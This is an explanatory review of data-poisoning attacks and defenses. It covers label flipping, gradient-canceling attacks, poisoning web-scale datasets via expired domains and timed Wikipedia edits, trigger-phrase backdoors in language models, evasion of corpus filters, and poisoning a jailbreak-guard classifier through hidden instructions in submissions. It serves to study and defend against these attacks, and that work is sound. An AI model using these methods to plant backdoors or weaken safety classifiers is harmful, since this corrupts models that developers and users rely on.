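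Neural networks were especially resistant to wrong labels. When the attacker added as many mislabeled images as clean ones, the two MNIST networks lost only about 0.1 points. A smaller experiment suggests that other models can also have some resistance. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) gave random wrong labels to 20% of 8,000 MNIST images. Logistic regression lost 7.1 points and a linear support vector machine lost 5.0, but a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, lost only 0.8.

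The experiment used a single random seed and no optimized poison, so it supports only the conclusion that random label errors hurt these linear models more than the forest. An attacker who chose which labels to flip might get a different result.

### Which models poison can produce

An attacker who broke into the defender's computer could overwrite the model's parameters directly. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) used this attack as a benchmark for data poisoning. Overwriting the parameters lowered the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy by 24.8 points, although it changed them less overall than TGDA had. Much worse models therefore existed at a similar distance from the original, and the question was whether poisoned data could lead training to one of them.

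Training can come to rest at a chosen set of parameters only if the clean and poisoned gradients there cancel out. If $g_{clean}$ and $g_{poison}$ are the average gradients at the target parameters and α is the poisoning rate, the condition is

$$g_{clean} + \alpha\, g_{poison} = 0.$$

For logistic regression with two classes, this leads to a simple threshold. Let $t$ be an example's score under the target model, with the sign arranged so that correctly classified examples are positive. Measured along the target parameters $w$, each example's gradient contributes

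$$\frac{-t}{1+e^{t}},$$

which can be arbitrarily large but never falls below about −0.278. If the clean data's average contribution is positive, the poison has to offset it with contributions no stronger than −0.278 each. The target is therefore out of reach unless

$$\alpha \ge \tau = \max\left(\frac{w^\top g_{clean}}{0.278},\; 0\right).$$

Suppose a target model gives every clean example a score of 2 or −2 and misclassifies 20% of them. The misclassified examples contribute 1.76 each and the others −0.24, for an average of 0.16. The attacker then needs at least 58 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. If the target misclassifies only 10%, the average is negative and the threshold is zero, so even a tiny amount of poison can produce the target model if there is no limit on what the poison can look like.

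The threshold applies to one set of parameters, though, not to every model with the same accuracy. If the attacker halves all the weights of the target with 20% error, its predictions stay the same, but the scores become 1 and −1, the clean average turns negative, and the threshold falls from 58% to zero. A high threshold for one bad model therefore doesn't protect the defender from another model that makes the same mistakes.

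For linear models with two classes and unrestricted poison, crossing the threshold is necessary and sufficient. If a filter or limits on pixel values restrict the poison, crossing the threshold is still necessary but may not be sufficient. The same is true for neural networks, where the poison also has to cancel the gradients in the earlier layers. Linear regression with squared loss has no such threshold, because an attacker who can use unlimited values can produce any parameters with any amount of poison.

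The attack that Lu and colleagues used to test the theory, Gradient Canceling, starts from a damaged model and adjusts the poisoned images until their gradients cancel those of the clean data as nearly as possible. It refines an earlier attack by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang. The table shows accuracy lost at a 3% poisoning rate, in points. The last two columns restrict pixel values to the range found in the clean images, which a defender could enforce with a simple check:

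| Model and data | TGDA | Gradient Canceling | With restricted pixels | With restricted pixels and Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.8 | 23.0 | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 1.5 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.1 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 13.7 | – | – |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.4 | 13.2 | – | – |

At a poisoning rate of 3%, far below the reported thresholds of 98% to 248%, the attack didn't reach its target models but still did considerable damage. At a poisoning rate equal to the threshold, it came close to the target, lowering the convolutional network's accuracy by 23.8 points, compared with 24.8 from changing the parameters directly.

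The reported thresholds are also higher than the theory proves for these datasets, because they come from the two-class formula. Lu and colleagues found that formula a better guide in practice, but the proven threshold is about a quarter as high for ten classes and about an eleventh as high for TinyImageNet. For the convolutional network, the proven minimum is about 25%, compared with the reported 98%.

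They also tested partition voting, the certified defense of Levine and Feizi, at a poisoning rate of 0.8%. With the training data split into 1,200 parts, the attack lowered the vote's accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 2.8 for a single convolutional network. But the vote's accuracy on clean data was only 95.5%, so it fell to 93.9% under attack, while the undefended network still reached 96.4%. With logistic regression, which lost less accuracy from splitting the data, the vote was more accurate than the undefended model, at 86.7% compared with 84.1%.

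All of these attacks fix the poison before training begins. In 2025, Bouaziz and co-authors studied a stronger attacker. They started from gradient attacks, in which a participant in shared training sends harmful updates directly, and searched for training examples whose gradients imitate those updates. In a worst-case setting, where the attacker can follow the training and keep supplying new poison, a small minority of poisoned examples could reduce a neural network's accuracy to chance.

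This is compatible with the threshold because fixed poison has to create a bad model where training settles, while an attacker who keeps changing the poison only has to keep pushing the model away from good solutions. Such an attacker is a greater concern for systems that learn continuously from outsiders' data than for systems trained once on a stored dataset.

### Does regularization help?

Regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang found that a stronger penalty generally increased the damage from their attacks on linear classifiers. Carnerero-Cano and co-authors argued that earlier tests made regularization look worse than it is because they kept the penalty constant as the poison changed. They found that the penalty reduced the damage when the defender used a small set of trusted data to choose its strength with the attack in mind.

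A small example shows how it can help. In ridge regression with unrelated features, a feature's weight is

$$w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2 + \lambda},$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a useful feature has both sums equal to 1,000, which gives it a weight of 1 without a penalty. A useless feature is almost always zero, so its sums are 0 and 1. An attacker adds one example in which the useless feature and the answer are both 3. Without a penalty, the useless feature's weight jumps from 0 to 0.9. With λ = 90, it reaches only 0.09, while the useful feature keeps a weight of 0.92.

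With λ = 10,000, the weight on the useful feature also falls to 0.09, and the model predicts nearly the same value for every input. The defender needs trusted data to find a penalty strength between these extremes. On validation data from the attacker, the useless feature would seem informative, and a weak penalty would score best.

In classification, a very strong penalty can also help the attacker by keeping the weights so small that no example gets a confident score. In a support vector machine, every example then affects the weights in proportion to its distance from the origin. The model therefore behaves much like a comparison of class averages, which a few distant points can distort. This may partly explain Koh and co-authors' result.

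The two findings are therefore compatible, because making the penalty stronger regardless of the data can increase the damage, while choosing it on trusted data can reduce it. Even a well-chosen penalty works only if the poison is limited in some way. If the attacker in the example uses a value of 300 instead of 3, the useless weight rises to 0.999 despite λ = 90. Lu and colleagues make the same point more generally for squared loss, where unrestricted poison can produce any parameters with or without a penalty. The choice of penalty also doesn't explain why Enron is so much easier to poison than MNIST, since Suya and colleagues report that their conclusions hardly depended on it.

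### Resistance to known attacks and proven resistance

The low damage figures in these experiments measure only what existing attacks achieved. On Enron, some attacks did less damage with more poison, so they were not the best possible attacks. Suya and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, more poison never reduces the damage from the best possible attack, because the attacker can add examples that leave the model unchanged.

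The convolutional network for MNIST shows more clearly that a model can seem hard to poison because the available attacks are weak. In 2022, the best attack available lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points at a 3% poisoning rate. A year later, Gradient Canceling lowered the same network's accuracy by 5.9 points on the same data, even with restricted pixels.

For linear models, a version of the 2017 bound estimates the most damage any attack could do, including undiscovered ones. At a 3% poisoning rate with no filter, Suya and colleagues calculated that no attack could push the error above about 20% on MNIST 1–7 or 35% on Dogfish. The best known attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. Like the original bound, these limits are approximate and probably too high.

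For neural networks on CIFAR-10, the gap between the accuracy that defenses guarantee and the damage that known attacks do is wider. Suya and colleagues note that even an improved version of partition voting with 500 parts cannot guarantee any accuracy at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Yet the strongest attack with fixed poison that they cite needed a rate of 3% to lower an ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to 81%. They consider it unlikely that an undiscovered attack could reduce accuracy to zero with 0.5% poison, since neural networks have so far been harder to poison than linear models, but no proof rules such an attack out.

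## 2023–2026: web-scraped corpora and language models

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. An outside attacker has to get it into a dataset of millions or billions of web pages and pictures without knowing which pages a developer will collect. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to do this without relying on luck.

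### Pictures that change after indexing

Publishers of large image datasets often distribute only a list of web addresses and captions, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put any picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user get different content from the same address.

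At 2023 prices, an attacker could buy expired domains for $60 a year and control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 pictures from its list of about 400 million captioned pictures. To find out whether people still downloaded such lists, researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

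Expired domains give an attacker more than enough images for targeted poisoning. In a simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images per target, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and the trained model mislabeled the chosen image in 60% of cases. Expired domains are much less promising for error-generic poisoning. Together they hosted only 0.71% of LAION-400M, while the strongest fixed attacks on image networks caused damage at a poisoning rate of 3%. The attacker also can't change the captions.

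A cryptographic hash prevents the swap. The hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The maintainer publishes a hash for every picture, and the download tool discards pictures that no longer match. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes, and the researchers added a check to the most popular download tool.

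The hash check also rejects harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would discard about 60% of the pictures still online. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes and would keep more of them, but attackers can design pictures that fool it. An exact match shows only that a picture hasn't changed since the maintainer indexed it, so hashes don't help if an attacker altered the picture before then.

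### Edits just before a snapshot

The second method works on sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site. Wikipedia takes a snapshot of its English edition twice a month and goes through the articles in a fixed order. An attacker can therefore predict when the snapshot will reach a particular article, usually to within about half an hour. If the attacker edits the article just before that, the false text stays in the snapshot even after an editor removes it from the site.

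Carlini and colleagues studied past edits, making none of their own, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. Estimates for other languages ranged from about 1% to 25%. These figures leave out account bans and limits on editing speed, so a real attacker would probably poison far fewer articles.

One defense is to snapshot the articles in random order over a longer period. If editors need 2.5 hours on average to remove a malicious edit and the snapshot takes 24 hours, the edit has about a 10% chance of being online when the snapshot reaches the article. An attacker who keeps restoring the edit from new accounts has a better chance.

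The other defense is to delay the snapshot's release and first apply any corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. According to the paper, extending the waiting period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of reverted edits from 50% to 90%. Both defenses depend on someone noticing the malicious edit, so they are weaker for rarely read articles, languages with few editors, and false statements that look plausible.

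Neither defense works for Common Crawl, a regularly updated public copy of a large part of the web and the main source of text for many language models. It has no trusted original to compare against and no editors who revert bad changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting content only if it appears on many different sites, but an attacker could set up more sites.

### 250 documents and a trigger

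A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Its developer first trains it on a huge, general collection of text (pretraining), then fine-tunes it to follow instructions. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported the largest experiments on pretraining poisoning until then.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They aimed to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish whenever the trigger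 appears.

The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is low for predictable text and very high for gibberish, and the team counted an increase of more than 50 as a working attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

Without the trigger, the poisoned models still worked normally and wrote coherent text, even though the 250 documents contained hundreds of thousands of random tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 documents can degrade a language model in general, and if anything, it suggests the opposite.

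In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues tested general ability more directly by giving Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The backdoored model's scores on eight standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's.

### Does the share or the number matter?

The success of the gibberish-trigger attack depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the attack worked about equally well on both. A larger training set therefore doesn't dilute the attack, contrary to what earlier work had assumed.

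Experiments with a single random seed suggest that some behaviors need much more poison than gibberish does. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that when poison made up 0.01% of the training tokens or less, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts by the end of training. Even in the smallest training set, 0.01% is 1.5 million tokens, more than three times as many as in the 250 documents.

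*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuning attack in which the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The finding that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples therefore applies to particular backdoors, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same of error-generic poisoning.

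### Why ordinary text may resist general damage

Clean data might dilute the effect of poisoned documents when both complete the same sentence. Suppose a simple model predicts words by counting them, and its training data has 10,000 clean documents that complete a sentence correctly and 250 poisoned ones that complete it wrongly. The model gives the wrong ending a probability of 2.4%. With 20 times as much clean data and the same 250 poisoned documents, the probability falls to 0.12%.

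If the 250 poisoned documents contain a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else, only gibberish follows that phrase in the training data, so the model predicts gibberish after it every time. Adding clean documents doesn't change this, because none of them contain the phrase.

An error-generic attacker has to change predictions across many subjects, in contexts that clean text already covers. If 250 documents have to cover 1,000 subjects, most subjects get none. This argument still needs a direct test, because a neural network doesn't keep separate counts for each sentence. Poison about one subject might affect others, and carefully optimized text might do more harm than counting documents suggests. Clean text also offers little protection on subjects it rarely mentions.

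Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage both mathematically and in experiments. Let ε be the poisoned share of the whole training set. If the loss is smooth and the clean data determine a single best set of parameters nearby, poison moves the trained parameters by about

$$-\varepsilon H^{-1} g.$$

Here $g$ describes the direction and strength of the poisoned data's pull on the parameters, and $H$ describes how quickly the loss on clean data rises as the parameters move away from their optimum. The clean-data loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move of size ε raises it only in proportion to ε². Reducing the poisoned share to a tenth would reduce the increase in loss to a hundredth.

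Real language models didn't follow this rule exactly. Halder and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training text contained poison, then compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was approximately

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

with an exponent $a$ that wasn't a whole number. Both $C$ and $a$ changed during training and rose with model size, so results from a small model can't simply be scaled up.

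They suggest that rare examples are the reason. In their simplified regression model, rare, extreme values carry some of the useful information. Limiting the influence of these values weakens the poison but also loses some of that information. For one plausible distribution of these values, the damage scales with the poisoned share to the power 2/3 when data are scarce relative to the number of parameters, and 3/2 when they are plentiful. Reducing the poisoned share to a tenth would then reduce the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second.

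If the same law held at very small shares, the general damage from a fixed number of poisoned documents would shrink as the clean data grew. The experiments don't settle this, because they used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies and kept the total number of tokens fixed in each comparison, so the number of poisoned tokens rose with their share. A direct test would hold the number of trigger-free poisoned documents constant and increase only the clean text.

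### Random tokens in the training text

The clearest measurements of general damage come from a study of accidental noise, *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025). Web text contains garbled characters from decoding errors and broken sites. Ru, Xie and colleagues imitated this by adding random tokens to the training text of a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters, then measured the model's loss on clean text.

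When random tokens made up 5% of the training data, the loss rose by only 0.2%. At 20%, it rose by about 1%. The clean collection had about 8 billion tokens, so a 5% share means roughly 420 million random tokens. That is a thousand times as many as the 250 documents contained, yet the general damage was slight.

Ru and colleagues attribute this to the lack of overlap between noise and ordinary text. A sentence in a news article almost never begins with random tokens, so the model can learn to predict noise without getting much worse at predicting ordinary text. Fluent false statements would overlap with true ones, because both begin the same way.

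Loss on clean text doesn't capture every kind of harm. The researchers also used features from the trained models for four text-classification tasks. With a simple linear classifier, average accuracy was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% random tokens, but it fell to 69.8% with 5% noise drawn mostly from a narrow range of the vocabulary. The drop disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier, so it may not matter much in practice, but it shows that the type of noise can matter more than the amount.

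Low-quality text may harm a model more than random noise does. Ru and colleagues cite earlier work in which low-quality data significantly reduced how much knowledge a model could store, and other work in which models deteriorated after repeated training on machine-generated text. Random tokens therefore poorly represent the range of text an attacker might publish.

AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with fluent but false medical text. The resulting models were more likely to repeat harmful medical errors, though their scores on standard medical tests stayed the same. The damage was to one subject rather than general, but it fits the idea that false text has the most effect where the attacker can concentrate it.

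### The Poison Fountain campaign

In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, a campaign to damage language models through their training data. The group asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' web crawlers to poisoned material. According to Futurism, the group wrote on its website that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species". A source told The Register that the group's members work for major US AI companies.

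Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes the poison as code with logic errors that are hard to spot. The stated aim is close to error-generic poisoning, since the group wants models to become less accurate and doesn't mention a particular wrong answer, but the errors would probably be concentrated in programming.

None of the coverage reports a measured effect on any model. Futurism says the campaign could "in theory" become a serious problem if it grew large enough. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also describes the wider movement's effects as possibilities.

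SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the campaign was inspired by research on how practical poisoning is, including with small amounts of malicious data. The 250-document result suggests that planting a trigger is feasible, but it is little evidence of how much poisoning general damage would require. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion training tokens. To reach 0.1% of that, the campaign would have to get 11 billion tokens past the crawlers and filters. If code made up a tenth of the training set, the same tokens would be 1% of the code, which might have a larger effect. Nobody has reported testing that amount of the campaign's material.

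### What corpus filters catch and miss

Developers filter web text mainly to improve its quality, but the filters also remove some poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much poisoned text passes the filters when an attacker posts it in comments on other people's websites. They replaced real comments in stored copies of web pages with poisoned text, then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open collection of training text.

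The table applies their survival rates to a million web pages on which an attacker tries to post:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Simple rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English-language check | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

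In the simulation, about 0.13% of poisoning attempts end up in the training data. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The real number of pages is probably higher, because the simulation didn't include moderators who delete comments or sites that block automated accounts.

The filters stop less poison than the low survival rate suggests. Of the pages that reached the filters, 5.5% passed with poisoned comments and 7.2% with the original ones, so most of the rejected pages would have failed without the poison. The filters evaluate whole pages, and a comment of about 40 words hardly changes the result.

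**Deduplication** removes repeated documents. It would stop an attacker who published one page at thousands of addresses, but it had no effect in Graf and colleagues' test because each comment was on a different page. A filter that compared paragraphs could catch repeated comments, but an attacker could then reword each one.

Quality classifiers learn to tell well-written pages from junk. They can remove gibberish and spam, but a false medical article in good English looks much like a true one. An attacker can also run the publicly available classifiers on a text and revise it until it passes before posting it.

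**Perplexity filters** use a language model to score each document and remove those that are too hard to predict. They catch random tokens easily. But a sentence that gives the wrong drug dose may be as predictable as one that gives the right dose, so the filter can't separate them. If the threshold is strict, perplexity filters also remove some unusual but legitimate text, as the earlier outlier filters did.

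Faulty code is hard for all of these filters to detect. Suppose a function should accept everyone aged 18 or over, but the programmer wrote "greater than 18" instead of "at least 18". The code runs, looks normal and gives the right answer for every age except 18. A test for that age would find the mistake, but a filter that only checks the text would probably accept the code.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish, which other filters already catch, but left about two-thirds of the false claims.

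**Source weighting** limits the influence of any one source without looking for poison. The developer decides how much of the training text comes from each source. Carlini and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later text collection. If an attacker poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, the poisoned text would make up about 5% of BERT's training data, 0.1% of the Pile, and 0.004% of Dolma 3, where Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents.

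Giving more weight to a trusted source protects against poison from other sources but makes the trusted source a better target. An edit to an encyclopedia has more effect if the developer repeats the encyclopedia several times during training. The snapshot defenses therefore matter most for the most trusted sources.

### An attack that survived eleven defenses

Draganov and colleagues tested whether filters could stop a targeted attack even if the defender knew how it worked. Their poisoned fine-tuning examples looked like ordinary short answers, but models trained on them came to favor a chosen person, country or religion. The attack still succeeded against eleven defenses applied to the data, including one in which another language model rewrote every answer and one in which the filter had a full description of the attack and its target.

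This is strong evidence against relying on filters alone. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the attack, and the researchers recommend auditing models as well as filtering data.

The result doesn't show that error-generic poison would get past a filter as easily. By default, every example in the fine-tuning sets was poisoned, whereas someone posting on the web controls a tiny share of a pretraining set. The attack also changed a preference, which can affect the wording of correct answers. An attacker who wants a model to make more mistakes of every kind probably has to supply text that contains errors, or text so poor that the model learns little from it. Such text gives a filter more to detect, though the filter may still miss a good deal, including fluent errors and faulty code.

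## Up to 2026: defending a pipeline in operation

The developer of a large language model filters its training text before one long training run. Developers of many smaller models repeat both steps every week, on data that the models' users send in.

Suppose a mail provider trains a new spam filter every Sunday on the last 20 weeks of user reports. Each week about 100,000 users report an average of five mistakes each, either junk that reached the inbox or legitimate mail that landed in the spam folder, so each training set holds about 10 million messages. An attacker opens ordinary accounts and reports junk as legitimate and legitimate mail as junk, hoping to make the filter worse for everyone.

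Most of the experiments described so far gave the defender information that this provider lacks. All its labels come from users, so it has no reference set that it knows to be clean. It also doesn't know the poisoning rate, whereas the tests of TRIM and Sever supplied the true amount of poison. Reliable labels arrive late, because a user may take two weeks to find an invoice in the spam folder, and by then the provider has trained two more filters. The mail also changes, and a new kind of phishing email looks like an outlier in its first week, even though the provider retrains precisely to learn such examples.

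The attacker can also respond to each release by sending test messages to their own accounts, seeing which ones the new filter blocks, and changing the next week's reports. Tests with fixed poison therefore probably understate the risk. However, this attacker sees only the finished filter, while the one in Bouaziz and co-authors' experiments could follow the training.

### What a good detector does to ten million records

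Suppose 0.1% of the 10 million records are poisoned, and the provider has a detector that catches 95% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean records:

| | Records | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Clean | 9,990,000 | 99,900 | 9,890,100 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 109,400 | 9,890,600 |

Only 8.7% of the flagged records are poisoned. Clean records outnumber poisoned ones 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging 1% of the clean records produces more than ten times as many false flags as correct ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 1,050 clean records.

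The detector may still be useful. If the provider deletes everything flagged, the share of poison falls from 0.1% to 0.005%, but 1% of the clean data is lost too. If staff read the flagged records first, at 30 seconds each, they need about 46 hours for each week's reports, which is roughly one full-time job. One in every 11 or 12 records they read would be poisoned, so the provider can't treat a single flag as proof of an attack and close the account that sent the report.

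Losing a random 1% of the clean data would hardly matter, but detectors flag unusual records. Suppose 50,000 of the records are in a language that few customers use, and the detector flags 20% of them. Those 10,000 records make up only a tenth of the false flags, so the overall false-flag rate can still be 1%. But the filter loses a fifth of its examples in that language and will probably make more mistakes on those customers' mail. Those customers then send more reports, which the detector may also flag.

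The 95% was also measured on attacks that the detector's designers tested. If an attacker adapts and the detector catches only half of the poisoned records, it misses 5,000, and fewer than 5% of the records it flags are poisoned.

### Source records and testing by source

Weak evidence about single records adds up if the provider knows which account sent each one. Suppose 100,000 accounts each sent 100 of the 10 million records, and the attacker owns 100 of the accounts. The detector flags about 95 records from each of the attacker's accounts and about one from each honest account. If the provider selects accounts with ten or more flags, it will find every attacking account and almost certainly no honest one.

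That calculation wrongly assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent. Customers who write in the rare language would have about 20 flags each, so someone has to look at the flagged accounts before blocking them. An attacker can also send one record from each of 10,000 accounts, so that no account gets more than one flag.

Grouping by source requires records of origin that an attacker can't forge. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, propose protecting training data with cryptographic authentication and a history of where the data came from. A digital signature can show which account sent a report and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the report was honest.

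Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, use the origin of the data to look for poison. Their attacker wants to lower overall accuracy and controls some of the sources but not all. If the defender has some trusted data, the method has four steps:

1. Divide the untrusted data by source, such as device, user account or software version.
2. For each source, train one model on all the untrusted data and another without that source.
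3. Test both models on the trusted data.
4. If the model without the source does better, remove the source and go on to the next.

This is similar to RONI, but testing a whole source at once takes far fewer training runs and makes small harms easier to see.

A second version works without trusted data. The defender randomly assigns half of each source's examples to training and half to evaluation. When testing a source, the defender also leaves its examples out of the evaluation half, because poisoned examples there would favor the model trained on that source. Baracaldo and colleagues show this effect in a small simulation with 200 genuine points and 30 poisoned ones. Removing the poison from training moved the boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to its true position at 0, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the evaluation data still contained poisoned points whose labels matched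 the bad model's predictions. When they removed those points too, accuracy rose to 93%. They tested this version only on this example.

The main experiments used simulated devices, simple two-class models and some trusted data. In one series, each device supplied 50 examples. With 20% of the devices compromised, accuracy was 62.1% with no defense, 65.9% with an improved version of RONI, and 72.8% with testing by source. Removing exactly the poisoned examples would have given 93.0%. With 10% of the devices compromised, testing by source lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%. The method removes a source whenever the model does even slightly better without it, so it can discard honest devices by chance, losing 50 good examples each time.

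The mail provider would have trouble using the method unchanged. Testing 100,000 accounts takes 100,000 training runs, and removing 100 of 10 million records changes the filter too little to measure. The provider could test larger groups, such as all accounts opened in the same week or from the same network. Baracaldo and colleagues also suggest adding each source to a small trusted dataset instead of removing it from a large untrusted one, which should make the effect of one source easier to see.

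They assume that sources act independently and leave collusion to future work. If two groups of accounts send the same poison, removing only one may hardly help, because the other keeps the filter in its bad state.

### Caps, and how much data an attacker can control

A cap limits how many records each contributor can add. Without one, the attacker's 100 accounts could each send 100 times the usual number of reports, for a total of 50,000 a week. They would make up 0.1% of the reporting accounts but send 9.1% of the reports. With a cap of 20 reports per account per week, they could send at most 0.4% of the reports. The drawback is that the provider also ignores extra reports from a few diligent users.

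Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, found caps highly effective in federated learning, where users' devices train on their own data and send only changes to the model, called updates, to a central server that averages them. Google trains next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard this way. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers had exaggerated the danger by assuming that attackers control up to a quarter of the devices. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter would be 250 million phones.

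They consider 0.1% of devices a realistic upper limit for an attacker who can only poison data. An attacker who breaks into devices and writes false updates directly might control 0.01%. At those shares, they measured the following accuracy with plain averaging and no defense:

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of devices | False updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
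| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Simple defenses removed most of the remaining damage. One of them, norm-bounding, scales down any update that exceeds a fixed size. With existing robust averaging methods, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings, even when the attacker controlled 1% of the devices.

This is a strong argument against judging a defense only by attacks that nobody could afford. An attacker who wanted to control 0.01% of a billion phones would have to compromise 100,000 of them, and Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a cheap phone costs about $25. But whether a two-point loss of accuracy is small depends on the model's owner. The same paper describes a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a commercial service and useful to a competitor.

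The mail provider also differs from Gboard in ways that help the attacker. If it has 20 million customers, 1,000 accounts are only 0.005% of them but about 1% of those who report mail in a given week. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service keeps fake accounts out, and they say that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning. A cap on reports per account also depends on keeping fake accounts out, since an attacker who can open 2,500 accounts can send 50,000 reports a week under a limit of 20 each. Shejwalkar and colleagues also rule out an attacker who adjusts poisoned data during training, because a phone's owner can't see the model while it is being trained, but the spam attacker can learn from each weekly release.

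Caps don't work if the provider can't tell which reports come from the same person. In *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) study systems for collecting statistics that deliberately hide this link by mixing everyone's messages before an analyst sees them. If each user may send a fixed number of messages, the analyst can notice that the total is too high but can't tell which messages to discard. Wang and colleagues also reject screening users in a first round and collecting data only from those who pass in a second, because an attacker can behave well in the first. A mail provider that gives more weight to long-standing reporters has the same problem with accounts that report honestly for six months before they attack.

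### Eighteen submissions to a guard classifier

The pipeline can greatly increase the attacker's share of the training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that guard a language model against jailbreaks, prompts written to elicit forbidden content. In a framework called Rapid Response, the defender collects each new jailbreak, has another language model write variants of it, and retrains the classifier on the variants. According to the paper, Anthropic uses this framework in its safeguards.

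The training set had 6,000 examples, half of them harmless conversations and half variants that a model wrote from about 900 collected jailbreaks. The attacker could submit jailbreaks but couldn't change the harmless examples or the labels. Hidden instructions in the submissions caused the model to write harmless questions instead of jailbreak variants, and the pipeline labeled these questions as unsafe. Each submission yielded about three training examples, so 18 submissions were enough to poison 1% of the whole training set.

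At that rate the classifier blocked 98% of questions on professional law and 100% of multiple-choice questions, while other kinds of question mostly still got through. These near-total failures are examples of targeted poisoning. The paper gives two rather different results for ordinary questions in general, which are closer to the error-generic case, and either result would make the classifier unusable. Its introduction reports false alarms on up to 88% of a broad range of harmless questions at 1% poison. Its detailed results show false alarms on 39% to 50% of queries in four ordinary collections at 5% poison, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% without an attack.

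Huang and colleagues tested two defenses:

- **Screening submissions.** A language model looked for hidden instructions before the variant-writing step. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. About two of the 18 submissions would get through, which reduces the poison from 1% to roughly 0.1%. For the hardest type of attack, it missed 24.1%.
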